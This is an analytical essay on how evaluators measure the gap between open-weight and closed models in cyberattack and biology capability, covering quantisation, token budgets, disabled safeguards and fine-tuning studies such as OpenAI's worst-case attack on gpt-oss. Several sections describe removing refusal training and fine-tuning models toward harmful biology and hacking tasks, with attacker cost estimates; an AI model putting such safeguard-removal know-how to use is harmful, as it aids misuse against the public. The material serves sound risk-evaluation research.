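Anyone who runs an open-weight model must choose how precisely to store its weights. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 8, a form of quantisation, halves the memory the weights need but can make the model less accurate. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in FP8, an 8-bit format, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users.

CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, to check that neither rounding to FP8 nor a configuration error had harmed the model. This rules out a serious fault but not a small loss. CAISI's GPQA-Diamond score for GLM-5.2 has a standard error of 2 points, so a loss of a point or two would go unnoticed. Small losses can matter more on long tasks. If rounding cut a model's reliability from 99% to 98.5% per step, its chance of completing 32 steps without an error would fall from 72% to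 62%. There is no evidence that FP8 did this to GLM-5.2, but if it did, the measured gap on agentic tasks would be slightly too large.

Lower precision can be the developer's choice rather than a handicap imposed by the host. Li and colleagues used Kimi K3 in a 4-bit format served by Moonshot itself. Moonshot's published weights take up 1.56 terabytes for 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 4.5 bits each, so Moonshot seems to have intended the model to run at about this precision.

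CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on servers it rented rather than through Z.ai's and DeepSeek's services, which it warned might give different results, especially in tests of safeguards. AISI didn't use the developers' services for the open-weight models it tested either. Testers who run the weights themselves can be sure which model they are testing, but they have to set it up correctly. Mistakes would usually lower the open-weight model's score and so widen the measured gap.

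Test conditions can still distort the gap when researchers use the developer's service. In Li and colleagues' experiment, errors in the data stream from the provider cut off 25 of Kimi K3's 62 Terminal-Bench 4 runs in PI, and the researchers scored those runs as failures. openJiuwen could ask a model to continue after an interrupted turn, but PI could not. Some of the 49-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 in PI therefore reflects an unreliable connection, which someone attacking a network could probably get around by reconnecting.

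### Safeguards in capability tests

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to reduce refusals and measure the most those models could do. With the safeguards on, a blocked request would score the same as a task the model couldn't do, so the closed models' scores would fall and the gap would look smaller than the difference in ability.

Whether to test with these safeguards on or off depends on the question. Testing with them off shows how far ahead closed models are in ability, and so what open-weight models may be able to do later. A comparison for someone choosing between a downloaded model and a public chat service today should leave the closed model's filters on. The gap in usable cyber capability could then be much smaller, or open-weight models could even be ahead.

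CAISI tested every model with its refusal training intact. It gives no reason, but a sensible one is that removing this training alters the model and can damage its abilities. CAISI can remove it from GLM-5.2 on its own, but would need the developer's help to remove it from Opus 4.8.

Testing an open-weight model with its refusals intact could make the gap look too large, since an attacker can remove them. Refusals probably made little difference to the cyber scores, though. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the institutes' attacks.

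### Equal tokens and equal money

AISI gives every model the same token budget, but the size of that budget can affect the gap. A larger budget widens the gap when the stronger model can still use the extra tokens. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11, and it would have tied with Opus 4.6 if AISI had ended the runs there. On the narrow tasks, AISI's larger budget didn't change which closed models the open-weight ones matched.

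CAISI counts tokens differently. Its budgets use weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

An agent rereads its history at each step, so its total input is usually far larger than the amount of new text. A run with 200,000 output tokens, 500,000 unique input tokens and 20 million total input tokens comes to 715,000 weighted tokens, within CAISI's limit of 1 million for hacking puzzles. The weights are close to the price ratios for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, so this budget is partway between giving each model the same number of tokens and giving each the same amount of money. CAISI's limit for SWE-Bench Verified is half as large. CAISI thinks budgets, along with prompts and scaffolds, probably explain why its scores on that test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. The lower scores needn't affect the gap if CAISI runs both models, but comparing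 its score for an open-weight model with a developer's own score for a closed one would exaggerate the gap.

Lee and Brumley limit each attempt to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one tool call. They argue that limits on money or time would penalise models whose providers charge more or respond slowly. Turns are also an imperfect measure of effort, because the models tested varied about threefold in how many tokens they wrote per turn.

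Comparing models at equal spending would favour open-weight models. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, a tester could run nearly two attempts with GLM-5.2 or about 71 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost about 45 times as much per task ($12.50 compared with $0.28).

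The figure of 71 depends heavily on caching, a discount for text the provider has already processed. At V4-Pro's launch prices, 100 million input tokens cost $1.45 with caching and $174 without it. On a host without caching, V4-Pro could cost more to run than Opus. Comparing V4-Pro with a flagship model also exaggerates the price advantage of open weights. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability, and found V4-Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

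Giving models equal tokens or turns is better for comparing what they can do with a similar amount of work. Spending the same amount of money on each is more relevant to what an attacker with a fixed budget could achieve, provided the attacker can keep trying after failures. If V4-Pro had a 1% chance of completing The Last Ones on each independent attempt, it would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 51% chance in 71.

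Those extra attempts are useless if the model always gets stuck at the same step, because all 71 attempts will fail. If attempts end at many different steps, a luckier run might get through, but if nearly all of them end at one step, the attacker would do better to get help with that step from a person or a stronger model.

In ExploitBench, an attempt without reminders cost $5.41 on average with Kimi K2.6 and $204 with Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K2.6's 123 attempts together cost about as much as three by Mythos Preview, but none of the 123 reached the middle stage. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run code of its own choosing. Kimi K2.6 had only three attempts at each flaw, so it might occasionally have succeeded with many more. But Lee and Brumley found that the weaker models often stalled well before their 300 turns ran out, which suggests that a larger budget alone wouldn't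 have closed the gap.

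## Fine-tuning studies of what open weights can be made to do

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can change its weights as well as its prompt, scaffold or budget. They do this by fine-tuning, which means training the model further, so a test of the model as released may understate what it could do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), malicious users can undo the training that makes a model refuse and can also train it to do better at a harmful task. Training on a task can add abilities the model lacked on release, whereas removing refusals gives users access to abilities it already had.

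The *International AI Safety Report 2025* points to numerous open-weight models that users have already fine-tuned for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that the difference in dangerous capability between safeguarded and modified models grew with model size in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families.

An evaluator who wants to know the risk of a release therefore needs the worst case, meaning the highest score that anyone with a given budget could get from the weights:

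worst case = highest score over all affordable modifications ≥ highest score over the modifications tested.

Testing a model as released measures only what it can do without modification. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats ordinary tests as a lower bound on the worst case and calls adversarial fine-tuning tests a necessary step before release. Fine-tuning the model usually raises the lower bound, but it can't establish an upper bound, because another team with better data might get more capability out of the model.

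### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b when it released the model in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested the resulting models. They did not release the modified weights.

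The study examined whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

The researchers imagined an attacker who has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who can't build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training software, which outsiders don't have. The scenario leaves out some plausible cases. METR (2025), which reviewed the methods, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

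Wallace and colleagues tested the released model, a version trained only to stop refusing, and specialised versions trained further in biology or cybersecurity. Comparing the released model with the non-refusing version shows the effect of refusals. Any improvement of a specialised version over the non-refusing one comes from added ability or better use of tools.

### Fewer refusals and better biology

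The biology tests cover planning an attack, knowledge that laboratory workers rarely write down, and finding mistakes in experimental procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests. The researchers compared the specialised biology model with OpenAI's o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Specialised gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
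|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | lower | within noise of all three |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 1 point higher | about level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | lower | slightly above DeepSeek |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | lower | significantly above all three |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek with browsing |

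Removing refusals produced its largest gain on the long answers. The released model scored zero because it refused the questions, while the specialised model scored above the approximate expert score of 20%. The jump is weak evidence of what the training taught the model, since the released model already had much of the knowledge.

On the other in-house biology tests, the released model seldom refused, so removing refusals can't explain much of any improvement there. Wallace and colleagues credit most of the biology model's gains to removing refusals and adding web browsing. An attacker could connect the released model to a browser without training it, so part of the apparent fine-tuning gain is closer to the effect of a better scaffold.

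Finding errors in laboratory procedures remained difficult even after the researchers added practice aimed at that skill. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested scored below the median expert's 42% on the evaluation that used published procedures. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on OpenAI's other three biology evaluations, so OpenAI's case that gpt-oss stayed below High in biology depended heavily on this one skill.

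The test on unpublished procedures supports that finding, but its human baseline is uncertain. OpenAI set the baseline at 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, which is roughly the third-best score. If we treat the test's 52 questions as a random sample, a score near the baseline has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way.

SecureBio's wider assessment was also less favourable to gpt-oss than the averages in the table. According to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio included agentic tasks and manual probing by experts, and found the modified model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

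### Hacking exercises and cyber ranges

Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking exercises at high-school, college and mixed levels, and kept professional-level exercises for the final test. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on these than the original, but its score fell within the original's confidence interval. It scored 3 points below o3 in the model card's results.

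Wallace and colleagues label the paper's intervals as 95%, but according to a footnote, they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of resampled scores, which makes them 90% intervals. The 95% intervals would be wider, so the improvement is still well within the range of chance.

The original model never refused the cyber tests, so removing refusals could not help. Browsing helped little, since the model made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most failures came from general errors in working as an agent, such as running slow commands past their time limits, mishandling tools, or abandoning a promising approach too early. Irregular gave a similar explanation for Kimi K3's failures a year later. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that cyber training failed to fix these errors, because gpt-oss had already received extensive training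 as an agent. An open-weight model with less of that training might gain more from fine-tuning.

The researchers also tried other ways to raise the score, none of which added more than 4 points. Repeated attempts could help eventually. To estimate how many, they fitted the formula

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the success rate of one attempt and α accounts for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it were 0.5, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones. The fitted curve put the number needed to reach 75% on the professional exercises at 367. OpenAI's model card gives 16 attempts per exercise, so if the researchers fitted the curve to those, the estimate extrapolates a long way. They think a well-resourced attacker could afford hundreds of attempts offline, such as when searching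 public code for flaws, but that so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

OpenAI's cyber ranges test planning more directly. The models tried each of the five ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty, with only the goal, with a rough plan, and with part of the solution code. Supplying a plan for the same network shows how much planning matters, which NIBench's brain scans could only approximate. Unfortunately, every model, including o3, scored zero when given only the goal.

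OpenAI's paper and its model card report different results for models that were given the plan. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero "unless they were given hints", which implies that some then succeeded. The model card states that no model solved any range, with or without hints. The difference might arise because the researchers tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, while the card covers the final one. If the plan did help, weak planning was part of the problem. If it didn't, the models must also have lacked the technical skill or persistence to carry it out, and the paper does mention that they often used hints poorly.

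A model can also improve slightly and still score zero. The model card gives 30 trials per evaluation, and a model that could complete a range 5% of the time would fail all 30 about 21% of the time. Since o3 also scored zero, the range results can't show whether fine-tuning moved gpt-oss closer to o3.

Small errors add up over a long attack, so even a one-point gain in reliability per step could matter. The researchers' professional exercises could not reliably detect a gain that small, and their training included no whole networks. The study therefore shows that practice on short exercises did little for this model's scores on other short exercises, but not what practice on long attacks would have done.

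### Did the release add little risk?

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss added only a small risk beyond what existing models already posed, though they accepted that it might add some new biological capability.

One objection is that OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but none of its open-weight rivals. Its researchers acknowledge that this underestimates the rivals' worst case. But the error makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. For example, if fine-tuning DeepSeek R1-0528 would have added 3 points on SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss's lead of 3 to 5 points would have shrunk to 2 or less. The researchers similarly note that most differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, so a rival that still beat it was probably more capable.

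The unequal treatment is a bigger problem for estimating how far open-weight models in general were behind closed ones, because it leaves the rivals' scores too low. The researchers included Perplexity Deep Research, a browsing product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, as a rough guide to what better tools might add. This helps account for better browsing, but not for training aimed at biological harm, which Perplexity had no reason to do.

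On questions about errors in unpublished procedures, which no developer could have trained on, even the original gpt-oss scored significantly higher than all three rivals. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim of little added risk. The rivals ran without browsing, which may explain part of the difference.

The evidence for the cyber half of the claim is weaker. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3 on the cyber tests, so they had no direct evidence of how it compared with other open-weight models. They relied instead on gpt-oss's low absolute performance for reassurance, which was reasonable in August 2025, when neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an easy cyber range unaided.

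The choice of o3 causes a different problem in biology, because the researchers used a version that didn't refuse, which the public could not obtain. A model can fall short of that version and still give an attacker more help than the public o3 would. Wallace and colleagues defend the choice as an upper limit on what someone could get from o3 by evading its refusals or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. But then attackers could probably get less from o3 in practice, and gpt-oss may have added more for a malicious user than the scores indicate. The objection hardly applies to the cyber tests, where the researchers used the ordinary o3 and it refused only 0.7% of the time.

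They also concede that their training may have fallen short of the worst case. The dataset was fairly small, with many cryptography exercises and no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and the scaffolds were simple. Restoring the dangerous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out might also have helped, but they doubt it would have brought quick gains because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without the same filtering. OpenAI's superior training software may make up for some of these limits, but it can't teach skills that the training data don't cover.

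Outside reviewers improved the study without fully resolving these doubts. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered urgent. For example, it gave the model practice on laboratory procedures and added a new test that the model could not have seen. METR considered five of its six urgent recommendations implemented but was not satisfied on the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't disclose them or its reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model was to OpenAI's thresholds.

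METR's review was also limited. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve the published account, and only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days were in scope. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

On balance, the evidence points to a small added risk in biology over the open-weight models of the time, with some doubt about laboratory troubleshooting. The cyber conclusion depended on 2025 models being weak. Wallace and colleagues warned against looking only at marginal risk, because successive releases could each add little risk but together reach a dangerous level.

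### Fine-tuning newer models

Newer open-weight models are stronger at cyberattacks, and Kimi K3 has completed the cyber range The Last Ones once. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights, so nobody outside Moonshot could have fine-tuned it first. AISI made no special effort with GLM-5.2. Both models' scores on the range are therefore lower bounds, as gpt-oss's scores were before OpenAI modified it.

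Later work shows that fine-tuning for security can help, mostly on tasks much shorter than a network attack. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small security model (8 billion parameters) built on Meta's Llama 3.1. After a final stage of reinforcement learning, its scores rose by 5.8 points on tracing reported flaws to their underlying type, 6.0 points on a similar classification test, and 9.7 points on identifying attack techniques.

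These are questions for a security analyst, and the model doesn't have to break into anything. The same stage of training raised scores by 36 and 45 points on two general tests of reasoning across several documents, so much of the benefit may have come from better reasoning or better-formatted answers rather than new security knowledge. The gains also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's small ones, because an 8-billion-parameter model partway through its training has much more room to improve than the finished gpt-oss had.

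*Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports that its seven-person team fine-tuned open-weight models to leading capability on agentic cyber tasks. These are the team's own results. If independent testers confirmed them, they would show that OpenAI's finding that fine-tuning adds little in cybersecurity does not extend to newer models.

Better data, more capable starting models and the developer's choice of what to leave out of the training data could all considerably change what fine-tuning can make an open-weight model do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing text about biological hazards before training made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning that material as adding safeguards afterwards did. It also concludes that researchers still don't know how to rigorously estimate worst-case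 behaviour under realistic tampering.

None of these studies independently measures how much further training would improve a current open-weight model at planning-heavy attacks. An evaluator would need about 62 attempts before training and 62 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 10% to 30%, so ten of each would be too few. At GLM-5.2's cost of $46 per attempt on The Last Ones, all 124 attempts would cost about $5,700, far less than the computing budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

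## Why outside tests cannot identify the cause of a gap

More attempts on The Last Ones would measure the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading closed models more precisely, but they wouldn't explain it. The developers made different choices about size, data and training, and a test score combines the effects of all of them. In the simplest case, each difference adds its own amount to the gap:

gap = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ,

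where each e is the effect of one difference between the models. A test reveals only the total, and any set of effects that adds up to it fits equally well. A second test gives a second total, but each difference may have a larger or smaller effect on that test, so the number of unknowns grows too. More tests help only if researchers already know what pattern of scores each cause produces.

Real effects don't simply add up, either. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, studied midtraining, a stage between the first large pass over text and post-training. In their version, the model reads whole software projects and records of AI agents at work. They gave NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super either no midtraining or 280 billion tokens of it, followed by shorter or longer fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on DeepSWE, a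 set of long programming tasks.

| | Shorter fine-tuning | Longer fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No midtraining | 6.4 | 11.7 |
| With midtraining | 12.4 | 15.7 |

Adding midtraining and lengthening the fine-tuning together raised the score by 9.3 points. Midtraining contributed 6 of those points if we add it first, but only 4 if we add it second. Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of a point or two may be noise, so these numbers are only an illustration. But when two kinds of training teach overlapping skills, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them, even for someone who knows exactly what the developer did.

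A gap between two models may also be due to luck. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) argues that even if researchers train several models with each of two methods and compare the best from each, a significantly higher score doesn't show that one method is better. Outsiders usually see one released model per developer, and they don't know how many candidates the developer discarded.

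### Rival explanations

The table lists the main candidates for why an open-weight model might trail a closed one.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Evidence that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller size or less training compute | lower scores on nearly every test | compute figures for both models; models of several sizes trained on the same data |
| Less reinforcement learning on agentic tasks | a larger gap on long tasks than on short ones | one base model trained with and without those tasks |
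| Thinner data coverage | weakness in particular subjects | a list of the training data; the effect of adding the missing material |
| Data filtering | weakness in subjects the developer considers dangerous | the filtering rules; models trained with and without the filter |
| Contamination | better results on public tests than on newly written ones | a search of the training data for test questions |
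| Distillation | good results on tasks like those in the teacher's outputs, weaker results elsewhere | records of where the training data came from |
| Hidden components of the closed service | a gap that shrinks when the provider switches them off | access to the bare model |

Several of these causes could produce the same test results. If the open-weight model had less practice as an agent, we would expect a larger gap on long tasks. But less compute could have the same effect, because small errors add up over many steps, and so could distillation, if the teacher's outputs were mostly short answers. Thin coverage and filtering are even harder to tell apart, since a model that never saw a text is the same whether its developer removed the text or never collected it.

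Contamination makes the measured gap too small if the open-weight model was trained on the test questions, and too large if the closed model was.

Outside evidence can still make some explanations less likely. AISI's range is private, so contamination probably doesn't explain why the closed models got further on it. The closed models ran without their system-level safeguards, so they can't explain the gap either. Neither fact helps us choose between compute, agentic training, data and distillation.

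### What closed access prevents

Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems that limit what researchers can learn from a closed model. One, the versioning problem, is that the provider can change or withdraw the model. For example, neither version of GPT-3.5 from the prime-number study is still available, so nobody can repeat the test.

The language model may be only one part of the service being tested. A service with a built-in calculator does better at arithmetic than its language model would alone, and hidden instructions or filters can also change the results. Researchers can therefore measure the whole service without knowing which part produced the score.

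A closed service typically returns only text, while open weights let a researcher see the probability the model assigned to every possible continuation. If GLM-5.2 fails to issue the right command at step 11 of The Last Ones, for instance, the researcher could check whether that command was a close second choice or very unlikely.

The table summarises which conclusions Michaelov and colleagues think each kind of access can support.

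| Conclusion | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The system did this at least once | yes | yes |
| The model performs at this level | only with a fixed version | yes |
| One model performs better than another | only with a fixed version and no unknown components | yes |
| A feature of the model explains its behaviour, judging from outputs | only with all three problems solved | yes |
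| Its internal workings explain its behaviour | no | sometimes |

The paper qualifies its "yes" for explaining an open-weight model's behaviour. Questions about the role of training data often require the data itself, copies of the model from different points in training, or both. Why Kimi K3 trails a closed model is one of these questions, and its weights don't include a list of its training data.

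The framework sets a stricter standard for comparisons than is needed to judge danger. If a hidden component accounts for part of a closed product's success at hacking, an attacker with access to the product still benefits. The gap the institutes measured is therefore useful for judging danger, even though it may not describe the language models alone.

Showing that a system can complete a task avoids all three problems. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, and later changes to the model can't undo that. The result shows what the whole system can do, whichever component was responsible, and the completed attack is sufficient evidence without access to the model's probabilities. Failure doesn't similarly establish that a system can't do something, because a model that fails ten times might succeed with a better prompt or scaffold.

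Contamination can limit how far an existence proof generalises. A model that had memorised the route through one network could attack that network but might fail on another.

### Halving the biology data

A developer can investigate causes that outsiders can't, because it knows how it trained its own models. OpenAI investigated such causes for gpt-oss. In the first stage of training, it had cut several biology-related datasets by about half and applied filters for hazardous material. It did not make the same cut for its closed model, o4-mini.

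Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini to estimate how much the data reduction had weakened gpt-oss in biology. Both models scored about the same on general tests such as GPQA and AIME, so if the missing data mattered, o4-mini should have done better in biology. The researchers gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss so that refusals would not distort the result. They found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general scores would predict.

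This is better evidence than a comparison between two companies' models, because OpenAI knew of one relevant difference in the data and checked that the models were otherwise similar in ability. But models with similar scores could still differ in size, architecture, other data and reinforcement learning, and an advantage in any of these could have hidden a loss from the reduced biology data. GPQA also includes biology questions, so it isn't an entirely separate check on general ability.

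The finding also applies only to a partial reduction. Much of what a model learns about a subject appears in many documents, so half of them may be enough to learn it. Removing nearly all of them could have a very different effect.

### Removing a subject from training

To test the effect of removing nearly all text related to biological threats, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch with and without it. Apart from the filtering, they kept the training the same, using the same architecture, 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens for each model. For the filtered models, they repeated a little of the remaining text to reach that total.

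The researchers compiled a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 biology papers and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The strong filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of the material for a final stage of 50 billion tokens. The weaker version used the same filter for the main set, but in the final stage the researchers ran a trained classifier on the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 5%.

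The team measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together.

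On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but their scores on unrelated subjects did not appear to drop. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology text.

These results suggest that outsiders could test any open-weight model that is weak in one subject by training it on material from that subject and measuring how quickly its scores rise. A rapid rise would suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that later training had suppressed it, while a slow rise would suggest that its training data had included little of the subject. The test would help separate refusals or suppressed knowledge from missing data, but it wouldn't show whether the developer had deliberately filtered out the material or the data had just never included much of it.

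The filtered models answered well when the researchers included a paper's abstract with each question, so filtering did not stop them from using information they were given. A filtered model with web access could therefore find some of the information its developer removed, and a test that allows browsing could fail to show the filter's effect.

The experiment provides limited evidence about the gap in cyberattacks because the models were small and not competitive with others of their size, the questions tested factual knowledge, and no model acted as an agent. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts in a small share of documents, but not on broad tendencies such as producing toxic text. Planning an attack probably draws on skills learned from many kinds of text, so removing hacking manuals might reduce a model's knowledge of exploits but leave its ability to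 plan largely intact.

Several leading developers say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that explained precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't use the study to estimate how much filtering affected any of those developers' models.

### Tracing agentic ability to training data

Controlled experiments on agentic ability are more recent. In addition to the DeepSWE test, Singhal and colleagues trained versions of a smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, on 100 billion tokens of midtraining data, with and without records of agents using tools. They then fine-tuned all versions identically. The table gives the percentage of tasks each version solved on two sets of software repairs and on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

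| Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Without agent records | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| With agent records | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

The agent records made up about a tenth of the midtraining data but produced most of the improvement. If an outsider knew only that one developer had used 100 billion tokens of software data and another had used none, they could easily attribute the gap to the wrong part of the data.

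Midtraining helped Nemotron 3.5 Super most on the longest tasks. It multiplied the odds of success by about 1.4 on DeepSWE but only about 1.07 on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on the Multilingual and Pro versions of SWE-bench fell slightly, though that may be noise. Better agentic training could therefore create a gap that is wide on long tasks and narrow on shorter ones, even between models of the same size. The lead of closed models over some open-weight ones in cyber tests follows a similar pattern. These experiments make agentic training a plausible explanation, but a larger or otherwise better model could produce the same pattern.

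Midtraining raised Lightning's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.8 points in the OpenHands scaffold but by 19 points in OpenAI's Codex. The agent records it trained on came from more than ten scaffolds, which may have taught the model to adapt to unfamiliar ones, though the researchers didn't test that separately. A bad match between model and scaffold can therefore be a result of training as well as a flaw in the test.

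Even a complete list of training data would leave out some causes of a gap, such as which parts of the data a model learns to predict. In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues compared two models trained on the same agent records. The model that learned to predict only the agent's own actions scored 37.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while the one that also learned to predict the output of the agent's tools scored 27.5%.

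Checkpoints can also show when an ability appears. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tests nine checkpoints of one model across five stages. At the third stage, the developers introduced agent records and increased the amount of text the model could process at once. If ability jumps at that point, the checkpoints alone can't show which change caused it. Finding out would require a separate training run with only one of the changes.

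*Youtu-LLM* (2025) provides some support from a different model family. It compared a small model with and without agentic midtraining, using matching post-training, and found that midtraining clearly improved results on most agentic tests. Each doubling of the number of training tokens improved performance by about the same amount. If the same holds for larger models, a developer with twice as much agentic data would have a steady but limited advantage.

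None of these experiments tested cyberattacks. Singhal and colleagues also did little reinforcement learning, because it was too expensive on the larger model and gave no clear gains on the smaller one. The experiments therefore largely do not measure how reinforcement learning affects performance on hard agentic tasks, which is one of the leading explanations for the gap.

### Contamination and practice

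A developer may not notice that test questions have entered its own model's training data. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that this contamination improves the usual measures just as greater capability would. It recommends checks from outside the training process, such as withheld versions of a test, questions written after the developer collected its data, and membership inference, which estimates whether a model saw a particular text in training.

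Outsiders can test any model on new questions, and the longer lags on private tests are partly evidence of this kind. Membership inference is usually easier with open weights because it often relies on the probabilities a model assigns to a text. These methods are less direct than searching the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items to find copied passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Nobody outside Moonshot could search Kimi K3's training data in this way.

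A model can also gain from practising a type of question, even if it has never seen the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) tried to remove this advantage by giving every model some practice before the test. Each model first trained on a single question with a known answer. It then answered the test questions repeatedly and trained towards the answer it gave most often to each, without seeing the correct one.

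In published results, a group of mathematics models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After practice, this lead almost disappeared, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's outputs, kept its advantage.

One objection is that the practice might have taught the original model mathematics, rather than just helping it show what it could already do. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half the questions and tested them on the other half, the scores were nearly the same. This rules out memorised answers as the main explanation, but the models may still have become better at mathematics in general.

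The method would be hard to apply to the gap between Kimi K3 and closed models. It changes a model's weights, so outsiders could use it only on the open-weight model. It also depends on counting identical answers, but two successful attacks on a network may share few commands.

### What can be learned from hundreds of models

The best case against such pessimism is that researchers don't need to know everything about two particular models. If enough models exist with different amounts of compute and different developers, statistics can estimate how much each factor usually matters. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the equation

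log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder,

using scores on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, corrected for guessing. The period term captures progress shared across the field, the developer term captures how efficiently a company uses compute, and the remainder is whatever is particular to one model. According to this equation, ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2.

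Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. They estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and find that the extra compute can account for the whole improvement. This is good evidence that scale drove progress over those years, and a reason to treat compute as a leading explanation for any large gap. It is much weaker evidence about the cause of a gap between two models released in the same month, which may have used similar amounts of compute.

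Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores. Differences between developers explain 14 to 34%, depending on the sample, though the paper's introduction gives 14 to 18%. Another 32 to 47% is specific to individual models. Even within one company, some models use compute 41 times as efficiently as others. On a test of difficult mathematics, the ratio is 186, possibly because some developers trained specifically for mathematics. Developers can also train specifically for agentic tasks, so compute could leave much of the variation unexplained there too.

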